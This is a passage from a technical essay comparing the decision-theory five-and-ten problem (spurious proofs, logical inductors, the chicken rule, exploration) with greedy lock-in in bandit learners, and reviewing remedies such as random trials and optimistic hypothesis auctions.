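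The same argument can't show that this agent takes the ten. The agent takes the five if a proof in favour of the five exists, so showing that it takes the ten requires showing that it will never find such a proof. This means assuming that the formal system is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't prove about itself. Readers worked this out in the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same material. If the programmer had swapped the two bills, so that the agent looked for a proof in favour of the ten and took the five by default, Löb's theorem would have led it to the ten.

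### What the order of the search changes

A fairer design would look for any proof about what taking each bill yields and act on the first one that settles which bill to take. This agent's choice depends on its search order. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten here, because the correct proof only requires reading two lines of U.

This doesn't work as well in more complicated worlds. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) discusses adding a long calculation to the part of the world program that produces the better outcome. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the theory behind these agents.) A correct proof must deal with the calculation, so it gets longer, while a spurious proof stays about the same length because it can ignore what happens in a case that never arises. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one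 first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly how search order matters for one kind of agent. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given sentence is provable. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this bill, I get this amount" is provable. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded amount.

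Suppose the agent checks 0 first as the value of taking the ten and 5 first as the value of taking the five. If it is provable that the agent takes the five, then every statement about what it would get by taking the ten is also provable. Because it checks 0 first, the agent records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. A proof that the agent takes the five would therefore lead it to take the five, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the agent checked 10 first for the ten, a proof that it takes the five would lead it to record 10 and take the ten, so the argument would fail.

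With possible amounts of 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the ten, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results:

| First amount checked for the five | First amount checked for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | Five |
| 0 | 0 | Ten |
| Any | 5 or 10 | Ten |

The agent in the middle row correctly takes the ten, but only because the tie-breaking rule favors the ten over the five.

The argument also requires the agent to know its own search order. Without that knowledge, even if the agent knows there is a proof that taking the ten yields 0, it can't conclude that it will find that proof before the proof that taking the ten yields 10.

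### Repairing the proof search

These results suggest the objection that the agent takes the five only because its search is badly designed. That is largely correct for this version of the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and checks each action in turn to see whether it provably leads to that outcome. If none does, the agent moves on to the next-best outcome. It takes the first action that passes the check.

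In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first looks for a bill that provably brings 10, finds the ten, and takes it. A spurious proof can't interfere. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take some action, then "if it takes this action, it gets the best outcome" would also be provable, because its condition is provably false. The agent takes the first action with such a proof, so it would take an action that it provably doesn't take. This is impossible if the formal system is consistent.

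Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents he studies, starting with the highest possible outcome for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best choice regardless of what outcomes the actions lead to. This order has the same effect as the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it won't take.

But the repair needs an oracle, which no real computer has. An actual theorem prover has to search in some order within a limited time, and its designers usually don't consider that the order could affect which statements are true. The repair also works only if there is a proof of what the best action brings, and there often isn't one when the outcome depends on chance.

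Soares and Fallenstein add that the procedure can fail when it evaluates a program other than itself. For example, a program might always output "Low", even though "High" would bring 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. Because the program provably doesn't output "Medium", one can also prove that "Medium" would bring 3. The procedure may therefore pick "Medium" as the program's best option, when the right answer is "High". It avoids this mistake about its own actions only because it acts on its conclusions.

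In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Demski agrees that searching for the best provable outcome handles the original problem well, but points out that it fails on another problem, Troll Bridge. A troll blows up the bridge if an inconsistency in the agent's own logic leads it to cross. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing would bring disaster, so it doesn't cross, even though the bridge would have been safe.

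### Agents that use conditional probabilities

An agent can also compare the bills by their expected value, given that it takes one or the other. The probability of getting 10 dollars, given that the agent takes the ten, is

P(gets 10 and takes the ten) / P(takes the ten).

If the agent is certain that it will take the five, both probabilities are zero and the result is 0/0, which is undefined. The same holds for every other amount it might get, so the agent has no expected value for the ten to compare with 5. This failure doesn't involve Löb's theorem. If the programmer makes the agent treat undefined values as zero, it takes the five, so its certainty about its choice was justified.

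The certainty is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A program's output follows logically from its code and its situation, so an ideal reasoner that knows both about itself also knows what it will choose.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. People often suggest that an agent always has some uncertainty, for instance about whether its hardware works, and any positive probability of taking the ten does make it possible to divide by that probability. But if the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious reasoning can still go through within that 95%. The value calculated for taking the ten may also be unreasonable, even though it is well defined.

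Suppose the agent would take the ten only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The chance of damage is one in a million, and repairs would cost 20 dollars. If the agent takes the ten, it must be damaged, so the expected value of taking the ten is 10 − 20 = −10 dollars, and the agent takes the five. Reducing the chance of damage to one in a billion does not change this expected value, because the probability of taking the ten and the probability of taking it while damaged shrink by the same factor.

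The calculation is correct as a prediction, since anyone who saw this agent take the ten should conclude that it was damaged. But that doesn't give an undamaged agent a reason to avoid the ten. The agent's estimate would favour the ten only if it thought it was more than three times as likely to take the ten undamaged as damaged, and it has no reason to think so while it reliably takes the five. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar example to argue that the undefined fraction is only part of the problem, because even a defined conditional probability can reflect what would cause the agent to take an action instead of what would result from it.

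In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a reader called Gurkenglas proposed an agent that always has a tiny probability ε of taking the bill it doesn't prefer. If it believed that the ten was worth nothing, it would expect 5 − 5ε from mostly taking the five but would actually get 5 + 5ε, so the false belief would no longer be self-fulfilling. Garrabrant replied that this agent is exploring, since it does take the ten with some probability. Uncertainty that never led it to take the ten would be unjustified.

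The agent could instead estimate what each action would bring without using its conditional probabilities. But *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that such an agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money, whenever the two kinds of estimate differ. It concludes that they should agree, although it regards Troll Bridge as a serious problem for agents that follow conditional probabilities.

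### Agents that use a logical inductor

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about what a program will return, without first proving or disproving them. It works like a betting market in which simple programs buy and sell contracts on sentences, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Programs that bet badly lose money and influence, so the prices improve over time. An agent that uses a logical inductor can be unsure what it will do even though it knows its own code.

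Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that it can still take the five forever. In his version, the agent faces the choice again and again. In round n its reward is

U = A/10,

so the five brings 0.5 and the ten brings 1. Before each choice, the agent looks up the market's expected reward given that it takes the five and given that it takes the ten. It takes the five if that expectation is higher, and otherwise the ten.

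Garrabrant then constructs a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. In every round, this trader pushes the expected reward for the five to about 0.5 and for the ten to about 0. No other trader has enough money to change these values much, so the agent takes the five.

The trader can do this indefinitely because its bets on the ten are conditional, which means that they are void unless the agent takes the ten. SamEisenstat, a commenter on Garrabrant's post, notes that a trader can build such bets from ordinary contracts. Suppose the market puts the probability of the ten at 0.02 and the expected reward from it at 0.01. The trader makes two trades:

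- it sells a contract that pays the reward if the agent takes the ten, for 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002;
- it buys a hundredth of a contract that pays 1 if the agent takes the ten, also for 0.0002.

The two trades together cost nothing. If the agent took the ten, the trader would pay 1 and receive 0.01, losing 0.99. But the agent takes the five, so both contracts pay nothing. The trader's bets on the five also lose nothing, because the price of 0.5 is correct. The trader starts the next round with the same wealth and repeats the trades.

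Traders who bet that the ten would pay well are right, but their bets are void too, so they never earn the money that would let them correct the price. The false price therefore doesn't violate the market's standard of good reasoning, which rules out prices that a trader could keep exploiting for profit.

The price is wrong in this case because no result ever tests it. The failure doesn't require a spurious proof. It doesn't require a division by zero either, because the market can keep assigning a small positive probability to taking the ten, so the expected reward from taking it remains well defined.

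Garrabrant's result shows only that some logical inductors behave this way. Another commenter, William_S, asked whether the rich trader represents a general difficulty. He suggested adding other wealthy traders to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum, so that the first trader would lose its money. SamEisenstat replied that a higher probability wouldn't be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. He was less certain about whether the difficulty is general. Logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often study worst cases such as this one. He expected these to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but called this a difficult question.

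cousin_it objected that an agent with an oracle for proofs doesn't have this problem, so the fault seems to lie in the logical inductor, which only approximates such an oracle. SamEisenstat agreed that ideas from the proof-based approach solve Garrabrant's example. The formula U = A/10 is part of the problem's definition, so it is easy to prove that the ten brings 1. If the market gave every proven statement a probability of 1 and kept its prices logically consistent, it would leave no probability for "the agent takes the ten and gets less than 1". The rich trader could then no longer push the expected reward for the ten down to 0.

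SamEisenstat replied that the example stands for decisions in which the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to, at least with its computing power. If the second bill's value depended on a calculation too long to finish before the agent had to choose, the agent would have to generalise from earlier rounds. If it had never taken that bill, no past result would contradict the rich trader's price. The proposed fix therefore solves the example as stated but not the harder decisions for which logical inductors seem most useful.

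### Why people take the ten

Konstantin Surkov also objected, in response to the online version, that people reason about their own actions and have no trouble taking the ten. Demski replied that people may well make equally absurd predictions about actions they know they won't take. Someone who is sure of taking the ten might think, "I would have to be blind to take the five." This prediction is harmless because it makes the five look bad and the five really is worse, whereas the formal agent makes the same kind of prediction about the ten.

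People also seem to avoid the problem by thinking only about the external consequences of taking a bill and ignoring what the choice would imply about themselves. Another reader, Ian Televan, said he is "selectively blind" to certain details when he imagines acting differently. Demski accepted this description but said the difficulty is specifying this blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

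Televan also questioned whether the proof-searching agent makes a mistake, since its program never instructs it to get as much money as possible. Demski answered that someone unaware of spurious proofs could easily write such a program while trying to build an agent that does well, and that researchers had once seriously proposed something similar. He and Garrabrant regard the problem as a sign that no one yet has a satisfactory account of how an agent inside the world should evaluate actions it doesn't take. They don't predict that future machines will choose five dollars over ten.

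The simplest way to imitate people would be to separate the agent from its world and treat its choice as an input that could take either value. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a version in which the agent evaluates how copies of itself would do if each were forced to take a particular action. This solves the problem with the two bills, because U depends only on which bill the agent takes.

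The right choice is less clear when something else in the world runs the same program. Garrabrant gives the example of an agent and its identical twin, who both get nothing if they take different bills. Suppose the agent treats only its own choice as open and believes that its twin will take the five. It then expects to get 0 from taking the ten, so it takes the five. The twin reasons the same way, so the agent's belief is correct, and each gets 5 when both could have had 10.

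## How closely the two failures match

An argument that greedy lock-in and the five-and-ten failure are the same problem might run as follows.

1. Both agents rate a good action low without good grounds.
2. That rating is why they avoid the action.
3. Avoiding the action removes the evidence that would correct the rating.
4. Both agents therefore have the same defect.

Garrabrant accepts something close to this. He sums up his logical-inductor example as "untaken actions are not observable," and he regards the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based agents as another form of the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a looser general pattern, in which a spurious counterfactual makes an action look bad and the agent avoids it. Avoiding it may then "remove any feedback which would 'correct' the problematic counterfactual," or "actively help the spurious counterfactual be 'true'."

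The argument above covers only the loss of feedback, which is also the only half of the pattern that applies to a greedy learner. The learner can't make its low estimate of A true by acting on it, because A's value is 0.7 whatever it does.

### Whether the low rating is unfounded

If a greedy learner starts with a uniform belief and gives up on A after a single zero, it is right to rate A below B at that point. Choosing B becomes a mistake only if the learner keeps doing it forever.

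The logical-inductor agent has less evidence. The low price of the ten comes from one trader's starting wealth, not from any observed result. An agent with a dogmatic prior likewise rates any deviation as disastrous before it has observed anything.

The premise fits the remaining agents badly. An agent that compares conditional probabilities and is certain it will take the five has no rating for the ten until a programmer supplies one. In the cosmic-ray example, it rates the ten at −10 dollars, which is correct as a prediction. The proof-based agent has a valid proof of a true sentence, which is about the strongest grounds it could have, but it has no justification for treating that sentence as information about what taking the ten would bring.

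A weaker premise does hold in all these cases, provided the programmer fills in undefined values with zero: the number the agent uses for the better action is lower than what the action would bring.

### Whether the rating causes the avoidance

Raising A's estimate to 0.7 by hand makes a greedy learner in the two-armed bandit take A again, so the low estimate was keeping the learner away. Avoiding A preserves the low estimate but didn't cause it. The estimate came from an earlier pull of A, and preventing the learner from pulling A again would leave it unchanged.

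The logical-inductor agent behaves in the same way. The rich trader's bets produce the low price, and avoiding the ten only preserves it.

With conditional probabilities, the order is partly reversed. The agent is first certain that it will take the five, which leaves the ten without a defined value. Setting that value to zero then gives the agent a reason to take the five.

The proof-based agent's proof and choice depend on each other, and neither comes first. This circular dependence doesn't start with an unlucky draw or a rich trader.

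### What happens to the evidence

The case for likeness is strongest here, because in every version the agent's experience fails to limit what it can believe about the action it doesn't take. Any estimate of A below 0.5 can survive a million pulls of B. In the logical-inductor market, a trader can set any low price for the ten at no cost, because its bets are void. In the proof-based version, every statement of the form "if the agent takes the ten, it gets x" is true once the agent takes the five. The undefined fraction works the same way. A conditional probability x has to satisfy

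x × P(takes the ten) = P(gets 10 and takes the ten),

and if both probabilities are zero, every x does.

This supports Garrabrant's view that the cases belong together, but they can be distinguished by a simple test in which someone else takes the ten in front of the agent and shows the agent the money.

- A greedy learner that can observe the rewards of both arms updates its estimate of the arm it isn't taking, so it recovers.
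- In the logical-inductor market, the contracts depend on what this agent does, so another person's ten doesn't settle them. It might still help if other traders could use it to prove what the ten pays.
- The dogmatic agent believes that its own deviation would be punished, and seeing someone else take the ten doesn't refute that.
- The proof-based agent learns nothing new. It already has the text of the program U, which returns 10 if the agent takes the ten.

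Missing evidence therefore explains all of the greedy learner's failure and much of the logical-inductor agent's, but it plays no part in the proof-based failure.

### Five and ten as a decoy problem

Slivkins and colleagues' definition of a decoy makes the comparison more precise. In Garrabrant's repeated version, the five brings 0.5 and the ten brings 1. The false model "the five brings 0.5, the ten brings 0" is a decoy because its best action, the five, is really inferior, and the model gives the five its true value.

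With fixed rewards, a greedy learner that starts by trying each bill once always solves the ordinary five-and-ten problem, because taking the ten returns 1 and rules out the decoy. It can get stuck only if the rewards are noisy or it never samples the ten.

Suppose the rewards are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 as in the theorem on decoys, and the learner considers only the true model and the decoy. It first takes each bill once as a warm-up. In about 31% of runs, the ten's reward is closer to 0 than to 1, and the learner chooses the decoy. It then takes the five every time. The five's rewards fit both models equally well, so the learner never switches to the true model.

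A learner that knows the payoff rule takes the ten from the first round, because the decoy is ruled out and only the true model is left. The same knowledge fixes the logical-inductor agent's failure if the market's prices must be consistent with proofs. The equivalent step for the dogmatic agent is to remove the hell environment from its prior, after which it takes A if the ordinary prior favours A.

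The proof-based agent knows the payoff rule and still takes the five. In bandit theory, a model gives each arm exactly one value, so a learner that knows the ten is worth 10 can't also believe it is worth 0. The proof-based agent can prove both "if I take the ten, I get 10" and "if I take the ten, I get 0", and its program acts on the second. That second statement isn't strictly a decoy, because a decoy is a false model and the statement is true.

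Knowing the rule doesn't help an agent that uses conditional probabilities either. The agent in the cosmic-ray example knows exactly what the ten is worth and still computes a value of −10 for taking it.

The theorem lets us predict whether a learner will get stuck if we know which models it considers possible. Someone who thinks the two failures are alike could fairly say that the proof-based agent behaves as if it believed a decoy, whatever else it can prove. But if an agent can behave that way after ruling out every false model, we can no longer use the theorem to predict anything about it.

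### Rounds, self-knowledge and untaken rewards

Lock-in does harm only over many rounds. After a single reward of zero from A, taking B is reasonable with one round left but a mistake with a thousand left, because another pull of A could improve hundreds of later choices. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, taking the five loses money even if the agent makes only one choice.

A greedy learner also needs no knowledge of itself to get stuck. It keeps a table of estimates and follows a rule, but the table doesn't describe the rule. Like a chess program, the learner is not part of the world it learns about. The same is true of AIXI, so the dogmatic prior can trap an agent that never reasons about its own program.

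This difference affects what "taking the other action" means. An experimenter can make a locked-in learner pull A once, and the learner will record the reward like any other. Making the proof-based agent take the ten changes its program, so it is no longer the program the agent reasoned about. It is logically impossible for the original program to take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call a question about such a case a "counterlogical" and note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't cover it.

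Bandit theory also assumes that an arm has a reward in every round, whether or not the learner chooses that arm. Regret makes no sense without this assumption. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops it and defines only the reward that the agent receives.

A choice called the Simplified Adversarial Offer illustrates the difficulty. One option gives a certain reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent always takes the certain 0.5. The other option then appears to be worth 1 in every round, so the agent has a regret of 0.5 per round, even though it would get 0 if it took that option.

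Lower regret can mean less money here. If the agent alternated between the two options, each option on its own would appear to be worth 0.5 per round on average, but the agent would receive 0.25. Its regret and its reward would both fall from 0.5 to 0.25 per round. Oesterheld and colleagues note more generally that minimising regret can require an agent to accept lower rewards.

The ordinary five-and-ten problem doesn't have this complication. The payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, so an outside observer can say that taking the ten would have yielded 10. When something in the world runs or predicts the agent's program, the payoff depends on more than the agent's action. A solution to five-and-ten would also have to handle those problems.

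### Is exploration a hack?

If the two failures were the same, exploration should be equally reasonable in both. Readers argued about this in the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post that describes a test for agents that must evaluate actions they might not take.

In this test, the agent reports what it expects from each action. It then usually takes the action with the highest expected value, but occasionally takes an exploratory action. It starts with an accurate description of its behaviour and receives an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. An agent that ignores the observation does reasonably well, because every action has some probability and it can calculate what to expect from each. An agent that uses the observation may learn that it isn't about to explore. Some actions then have zero probability, so their values are undefined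 again.

Suppose an agent expects to take the five except in the 1% of cases where it explores and takes the ten. The probability that it takes the ten is 0.01, and so is the probability that it takes the ten and gets 10 dollars. Dividing the second by the first gives 1, so the agent expects 10 dollars from taking the ten. If it then learns that it isn't exploring, both probabilities become zero and the ratio is undefined. By contrast, if a bandit learner has averaged 0.7 over 20 exploratory pulls of A, learning that the next round isn't exploratory doesn't change that average.

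One commenter was fairly sure that exploration is a hack. In this commenter's view, good decisions shouldn't require random slips, and a proper theory would rely on the uncertainty an agent naturally has while it is still thinking and might find a good argument for any option. Someone asked in another comment why, in that case, nearly all bandit algorithms use exploration to prevent "spurious underestimates of the value associated with a lever." Someone replied that a bandit problem has many rounds, so the learner can use later what it finds out early. According to this reply, exploration is a hack when it is used in a one-shot problem only to make the counterfactuals well defined.

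In a reply collected in *All of Nisan's Comments + Replies*, Nisan agreed that exploration is a "hack" but didn't object to it for the time being. He thought an agent needs some source of "non-dogmatism," and that choosing that source is a separate question from how to evaluate counterfactuals.

A commenter in a related discussion of evidential decision theory drew the same distinction. That theory rates an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it has taken the action, so it uses the conditional probabilities that can become 0/0. The commenter compared adding a little noise here to differentiation in calculus, which avoids dividing by zero by letting a quantity approach zero. In reinforcement learning, the commenter thought, noise is more like simulated annealing, a search method that makes random moves early on to avoid settling on a poor solution.

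The distinction holds up well for a single choice. With a 1% chance of exploring, the agent in the example above can calculate the value of the ten before ever taking it, because the calculation only requires that exploration be possible. A bandit learner with the same 1% chance learns nothing about A until it pulls A.

The comparison with calculus also shows a weakness in using noise this way. However small the noise, the value of the ten is 10 if the noise affects a healthy agent's choice and −10 if it comes only from cosmic rays. The value depends on why the agent might take the ten, and the fraction doesn't indicate which reason to consider. The same example counts against relying on natural uncertainty. In a standard bandit, however, the reason for a pull doesn't matter, because A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 whether the learner pulls it by chance, by plan or by mistake.

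The best reply is that five-and-ten doesn't have to be a one-shot problem. In Garrabrant's logical-inductor version, the agent chooses repeatedly, and occasional random choices would give it data on what happened when earlier, simpler versions of itself took the ten. Exploration serves the same purpose in a bandit. It is therefore sensible in this version of five-and-ten, as it is in bandits, but a hack in the one-shot version.

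A commenter on *Open problems regarding counterfactuals* thought that the problem with exploration already arises in ordinary reinforcement learning, without any unusual decision theory. The commenter suggested that people cope because the world is fairly regular, evolution gave them useful instincts, and parents and earlier generations pass on what they know, such as that hot stoves are dangerous. This explains well how a learner can avoid both dangerous experiments and lasting ignorance, but it doesn't apply to the proof-based agent, which fails even though it has all the relevant knowledge.

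Oesterheld and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They accept that randomising over actions would address Garrabrant's example, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. Their own theory does require an agent to keep testing any strategy whose promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get. So one can hold that an agent should test its low estimates of actions without requiring it to act at random.

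### Which cases are closest

The table compares greedy lock-in with the four other cases, from the closest to the most distant.

| Case | Source of the low value | Effect of taking the action once | Does knowing the payoff rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy lock-in | Unlucky results or a starting belief | Adds a result, which usually raises the estimate | Yes |
| Logical inductor | A trader's starting wealth | Costs the trader money | Yes, if prices must respect proofs |
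| Dogmatic prior | A starting belief in punishment | Any positive reward refutes the belief | Yes, if it rules out the punishment |
| Undefined probabilities | Certainty about the agent's own choice | Contradicts that certainty | No |
| Proof search | A proof about the agent's own program | Impossible without changing the program | No |

The logical-inductor agent is the closest match because it follows the greedy rule, and the false price lasts for the same reason a low estimate of A does. The match isn't perfect because the market also assigns a probability to the agent's own choice, although Garrabrant's construction doesn't require the agent to be certain of that choice. His result shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

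The dogmatic prior could arguably go first instead, because neither it nor a bandit learner's lock-in requires an agent to reason about itself. But the agent that Leike and Hutter studied plans ahead rather than acting greedily, and it would give up immediate reward for information if it expected the information to be worth it. That makes it closer to the learner that follows the Gittins index and gives up on A deliberately.

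An undefined probability resembles an arm that the learner has never tried. If the programmer replaces the undefined value with zero, the agent acts like a greedy learner that starts with every estimate at zero and happens to choose the five first. Its estimate for the five rises to 5 while its estimate for the ten stays at 0, so it never tries the ten. The resemblance ends if the agent does take the ten, because a bandit learner keeps that result, whereas this agent loses the value of the ten again as soon as it is certain that it won't take it. The cosmic-ray version resembles greedy lock-in even less, because the low value is a correct prediction.

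The proof-based agent's failure is the least like greedy lock-in. The agent has no shortage of data, it has proved its low valuation of the good action, and it can fail even if it chooses only once. Searching for longer allows it to find the spurious proof, whereas more warm-up data makes a greedy learner less likely to get stuck.

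## Which remedies carry over to the five-and-ten problem

The logical-inductor agent most resembles a greedy learner, so the bandit remedies should help it most. *Logical Induction* (2016), which introduced logical inductors, gives intuitive reasons to expect them to form reasonable beliefs about things that can't happen. A year later, Garrabrant's example showed that the paper's standard of good reasoning doesn't guarantee such beliefs. The first repair he discusses is random trials.

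### Random trials for the logical-inductor agent

In Garrabrant's repaired version, the agent takes each bill with a small probability ε, regardless of the market's estimates. Otherwise it takes the bill with the higher expected reward, as before. A pseudorandom rule determines when it explores.

Without exploration, the rich trader's bets against the ten were safe because they were void in every round. With ε = 0.01, about one round in a hundred settles them. A bet that the ten brings only 0.01 loses 0.99 when the agent takes the ten and gets 1. If the trader risks its whole wealth on such bets, the first exploratory ten ruins it. If it risks a tenth of its wealth each time, it has about 1% left after 44 exploratory tens, or roughly 4,400 rounds. A trader that bets on the ten at a price of 0.01 multiplies its stake by a hundred each time. As money moves to such traders, the expected reward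 for the ten rises, and once it passes 0.5 the agent takes the ten by choice.

From then on the agent takes the five only when it explores, so it takes the ten in all but a fraction ε of rounds. Garrabrant's claim is strictly about the lower density of fives, so their fraction may rise above ε for a while, as long as it keeps coming back down. The agent loses 0.5 each time it takes the five, so at ε = 0.01 it loses 0.005 per round on average, forever. Its regret grows linearly, like that of an epsilon-greedy learner with a constant ε.

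Lowering ε over time reduces this loss, but ε can fall too fast here as well. If ε starts at one half and halves each round, the agent explores the ten once on average over its whole life, and a cautious trader can survive that.

A small ε also makes the market's estimates less reliable. The expected reward for the ten is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of taking the ten. At ε = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the expected reward by 0.1. At ε = 0.001, the same error changes it by 1, which is the whole value of the ten. *Musings on Exploration*, an opinion piece on exploration in decision theory, cites a general theorem on this loss of accuracy for rare events.

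The designer could avoid trials by giving the starting wealth to other traders. That solves the example, but the designer must already know which traders are misleading.

### Trials that the agent can foresee

A bandit learner can explore on a fixed schedule. If it pulls the lower-rated arm every hundredth round, the rewards count toward that arm's average like any others, even though the learner knows the schedule.

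Exploring on a fixed schedule would not help the logical-inductor agent. If the agent took the ten in rounds 100, 200, 300 and so on, the market would soon predict the pattern. The rich trader could then stay out of those rounds and bet against the ten in all the others, where its bets would still be void. The agent would see a correct price for the ten only in the scheduled rounds, when it would take the ten whatever the price.

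Demski and Garrabrant therefore require that the agent can't predict whether it is about to explore. They argue that an agent that knows it won't explore may be able to work out its own action, which brings back the undefined probabilities and spurious proofs. It could also treat rounds without exploration as a separate case and not apply what it learned by exploring. *Predictable Exploration* describes the same problem for a logical inductor that can easily predict its pseudorandom source.

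Exploring only at the start doesn't help either. According to *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, an early stage of the inductor can do the exploring, but later stages then learn which action the agent won't take, and the original problem returns.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest making exploration hard to foresee by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of the one it will take. Suppose the agent takes the ten whenever the market probability of the ten is below 1%. Traders who bought the contract on the ten at such a price then profit. If the price is higher and the agent would otherwise take the five, traders who sold the contract profit. Trading should therefore hold the price near 1%, so the agent should take the ten in about one round in a hundred, and no trader should be able to tell reliably which one.

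The trials come as a surprise, which makes no difference when the agent is choosing between two bills on a table but can matter when something else in the world predicts the agent's choice.

### The chicken rule

For an agent that searches for proofs, the chicken rule serves the same purpose as random trials without sacrificing any reward. Before comparing the bills, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill. If it finds such a proof, it takes that bill. Benson-Tilsen credits the rule to Vladimir Nesov, and its name comes from the phrase "playing chicken with the universe".

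The rule blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. Let P again be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The text of the world program also proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10". The agent can't get both 0 and 10, so it is provable that the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. The agent finds this proof in its first check and takes the ten.
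4. It gets 10, so P is false.

Löb's theorem requires the formal system to show that if P is provable, it is true. The system could show this without the rule, but with the rule it can show only that if P is provable, it is false, so the theorem doesn't apply. As long as the system proves only true sentences, P has no proof. The same reasoning rules out a proof of any false statement about what taking the ten would bring, so the agent finds only the correct one and takes the ten.

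Unlike an exploring agent, this agent wastes no rounds, because it never has to carry out its threat. The threat still works because the formal system can't prove that the rule will never apply, which would amount to proving its own consistency. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* observes that the agent can't know that the exploration won't occur, so it can still reason about both bills.

Benson-Tilsen's version needs an oracle for provability. A commenter on *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, a post whose author rediscovered the rule independently, wrote that the result also holds without an oracle, for proofs of limited length. The first check must then cover somewhat longer proofs than the later one, because the proof that the agent doesn't take the ten is longer than the spurious proof it comes from.

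Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, although he thinks this may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thinks such an agent might, if it could see that deleting the rule would leave it unable to reason about actions it doesn't take.

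The rule is also hard to translate into probabilities. The obvious version, in which the agent takes any action that has probability 0, may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal. The action's value is then defined, but it isn't guaranteed to be reasonable.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that spurious proofs can bypass the rule. An agent might always picture the number it is about to choose, and no other. Suppose brain scans show that it will picture a 5. If it took the ten, it would have to picture a 10 as well, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the ten is worth nothing. According to the post, the rule doesn't help because the agent proves something about its mental picture, not about its choice.

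This objection seems to fail against an agent that searches thoroughly. If it is provable that the agent pictures only a 5, and that taking the ten would mean picturing a 10, then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take the ten. The first check finds that proof and the agent takes the ten, so the scans can't have been right about an agent that follows the rule. The objection does apply to an agent whose first check stops too early. The post also complains more generally that the rule excludes one kind of contradiction without defining what it means to ask what would result from an action the agent doesn't take, and that complaint stands.

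### Optimism: hypotheses that must keep their promises

Optimism gives the most complete remedy for the repeated problem. Oesterheld and colleagues define a "boundedly rational inductive agent", which learns from a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates its own reward in every round, and it must meet two conditions.

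- Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, tests must show that the hypothesis breaks its promises.

A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is

record = sum over its tests of (reward received − reward promised).

The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if its own estimate is lower than the hypothesis's promise. It may reject the same hypothesis infinitely often only if that hypothesis's record falls without limit over those rounds.

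In Garrabrant's repeated problem, taking the five brings 0.5 and taking the ten brings 1. Every test of the hypothesis "take the ten, get 1" brings exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record is always 0. The agent may therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be 1. Because the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, its average reward must also approach 1. If it takes the five in a share f of rounds, its average reward is 1 − 0.5 × f, so f must shrink to zero.

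An agent that took the five forever and expected 0.5 would violate the second condition, because it would reject "take the ten, get 1" in every round without a single failed test. In the logical-inductor market, a low price for the ten can persist without being tested, but here the agent needs failed tests before it can keep a low estimate. A hypothesis also promises a reward only for the option it recommends, so it can't bet that another option is bad, as the rich trader did.

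Foreseeable tests do no harm in this problem either. The statement "Take the ten, get 1" applies to every round, so the agent can't accept it in test rounds and keep rejecting it in the others.

The theory also covers rewards that the agent can't work out in advance, which Garrabrant's example was meant to represent. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.4, and the other gives a very remote binary digit of π, a different one each round. The agent can't compute these digits in time, and about half of them are 1. If a hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49, its record rises by about 0.01 per test on average, unless the agent's tests coincide with the zeros, which would require predicting them. The agent must therefore come to expect at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5, and the agent can get an average reward close to 0.5 only by choosing the digit nearly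 every time.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money. In every round it bids its promised reward, or everything in its account if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent obtains. A hypothesis therefore loses money only by promising too much.

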